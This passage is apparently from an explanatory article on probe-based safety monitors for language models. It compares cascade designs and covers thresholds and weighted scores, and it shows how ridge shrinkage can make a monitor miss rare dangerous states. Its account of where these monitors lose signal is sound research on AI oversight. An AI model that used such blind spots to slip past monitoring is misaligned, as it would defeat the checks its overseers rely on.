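A permissive first stage can also tolerate some of the uneven shrinkage that a ridge penalty causes. In the running example, the unpenalized predictions have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10.6. A first stage that escalates 5.5% of conversations, as Anthropic's does, would have a threshold of about 37, compared with about 55 for a single-stage monitor that refuses 0.05%.

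In the earlier ridge example, a dangerous state has a true risk of 80. With 30 training examples, the penalized probe predicts 46, so a cascade's first stage would escalate the conversation, while the single-stage monitor would miss it. With only three examples, the probe predicts 24, and both monitors would miss it. A cascade can therefore make up for a moderate understatement of risk, but not when the probe has lost nearly all of a rare state's signal.

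In Google's cascade, the language model alone decides the cases between the two thresholds, so an understated probe score has no further effect once a case is escalated. In Anthropic's monitor, the probe still contributes 55% of the final score after escalation. If a penalty lowers the probe's score for a rare attack by 4 points, the final score falls by 2.2 points, and the Haiku classifier would have to score the attack 4.9 points higher to make up for it.

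Uniform shrinkage can affect this weighted sum too. If a refit multiplied the probe's scores by 0.7, the probe's share of the total weight would fall from 55% to 46%. This would probably do little damage once the operator reset the thresholds, because equal weights were close to the best choice when Cunningham and colleagues tested a similar combination.

None of these results isolates the effect of a penalty. The main comparisons vary the pooling rule, the loss, the layers, the labels or the amount of training data. Reflection AI used a weight decay of 0.01 for all the probes in its main comparison, so that comparison can't show the effect of changing it. The ridge formula also doesn't apply directly to Reflection AI's recurrent probe, which isn't linear.

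The three detailed accounts also don't include a probe for a graded internal state. The nearest case is Anthropic's use of soft labels, which are probabilities of harm supplied by another classifier instead of yes/no labels. But a soft label measures how certain that classifier is of harm, not how severe the harm is, and yes/no labels worked about as well.
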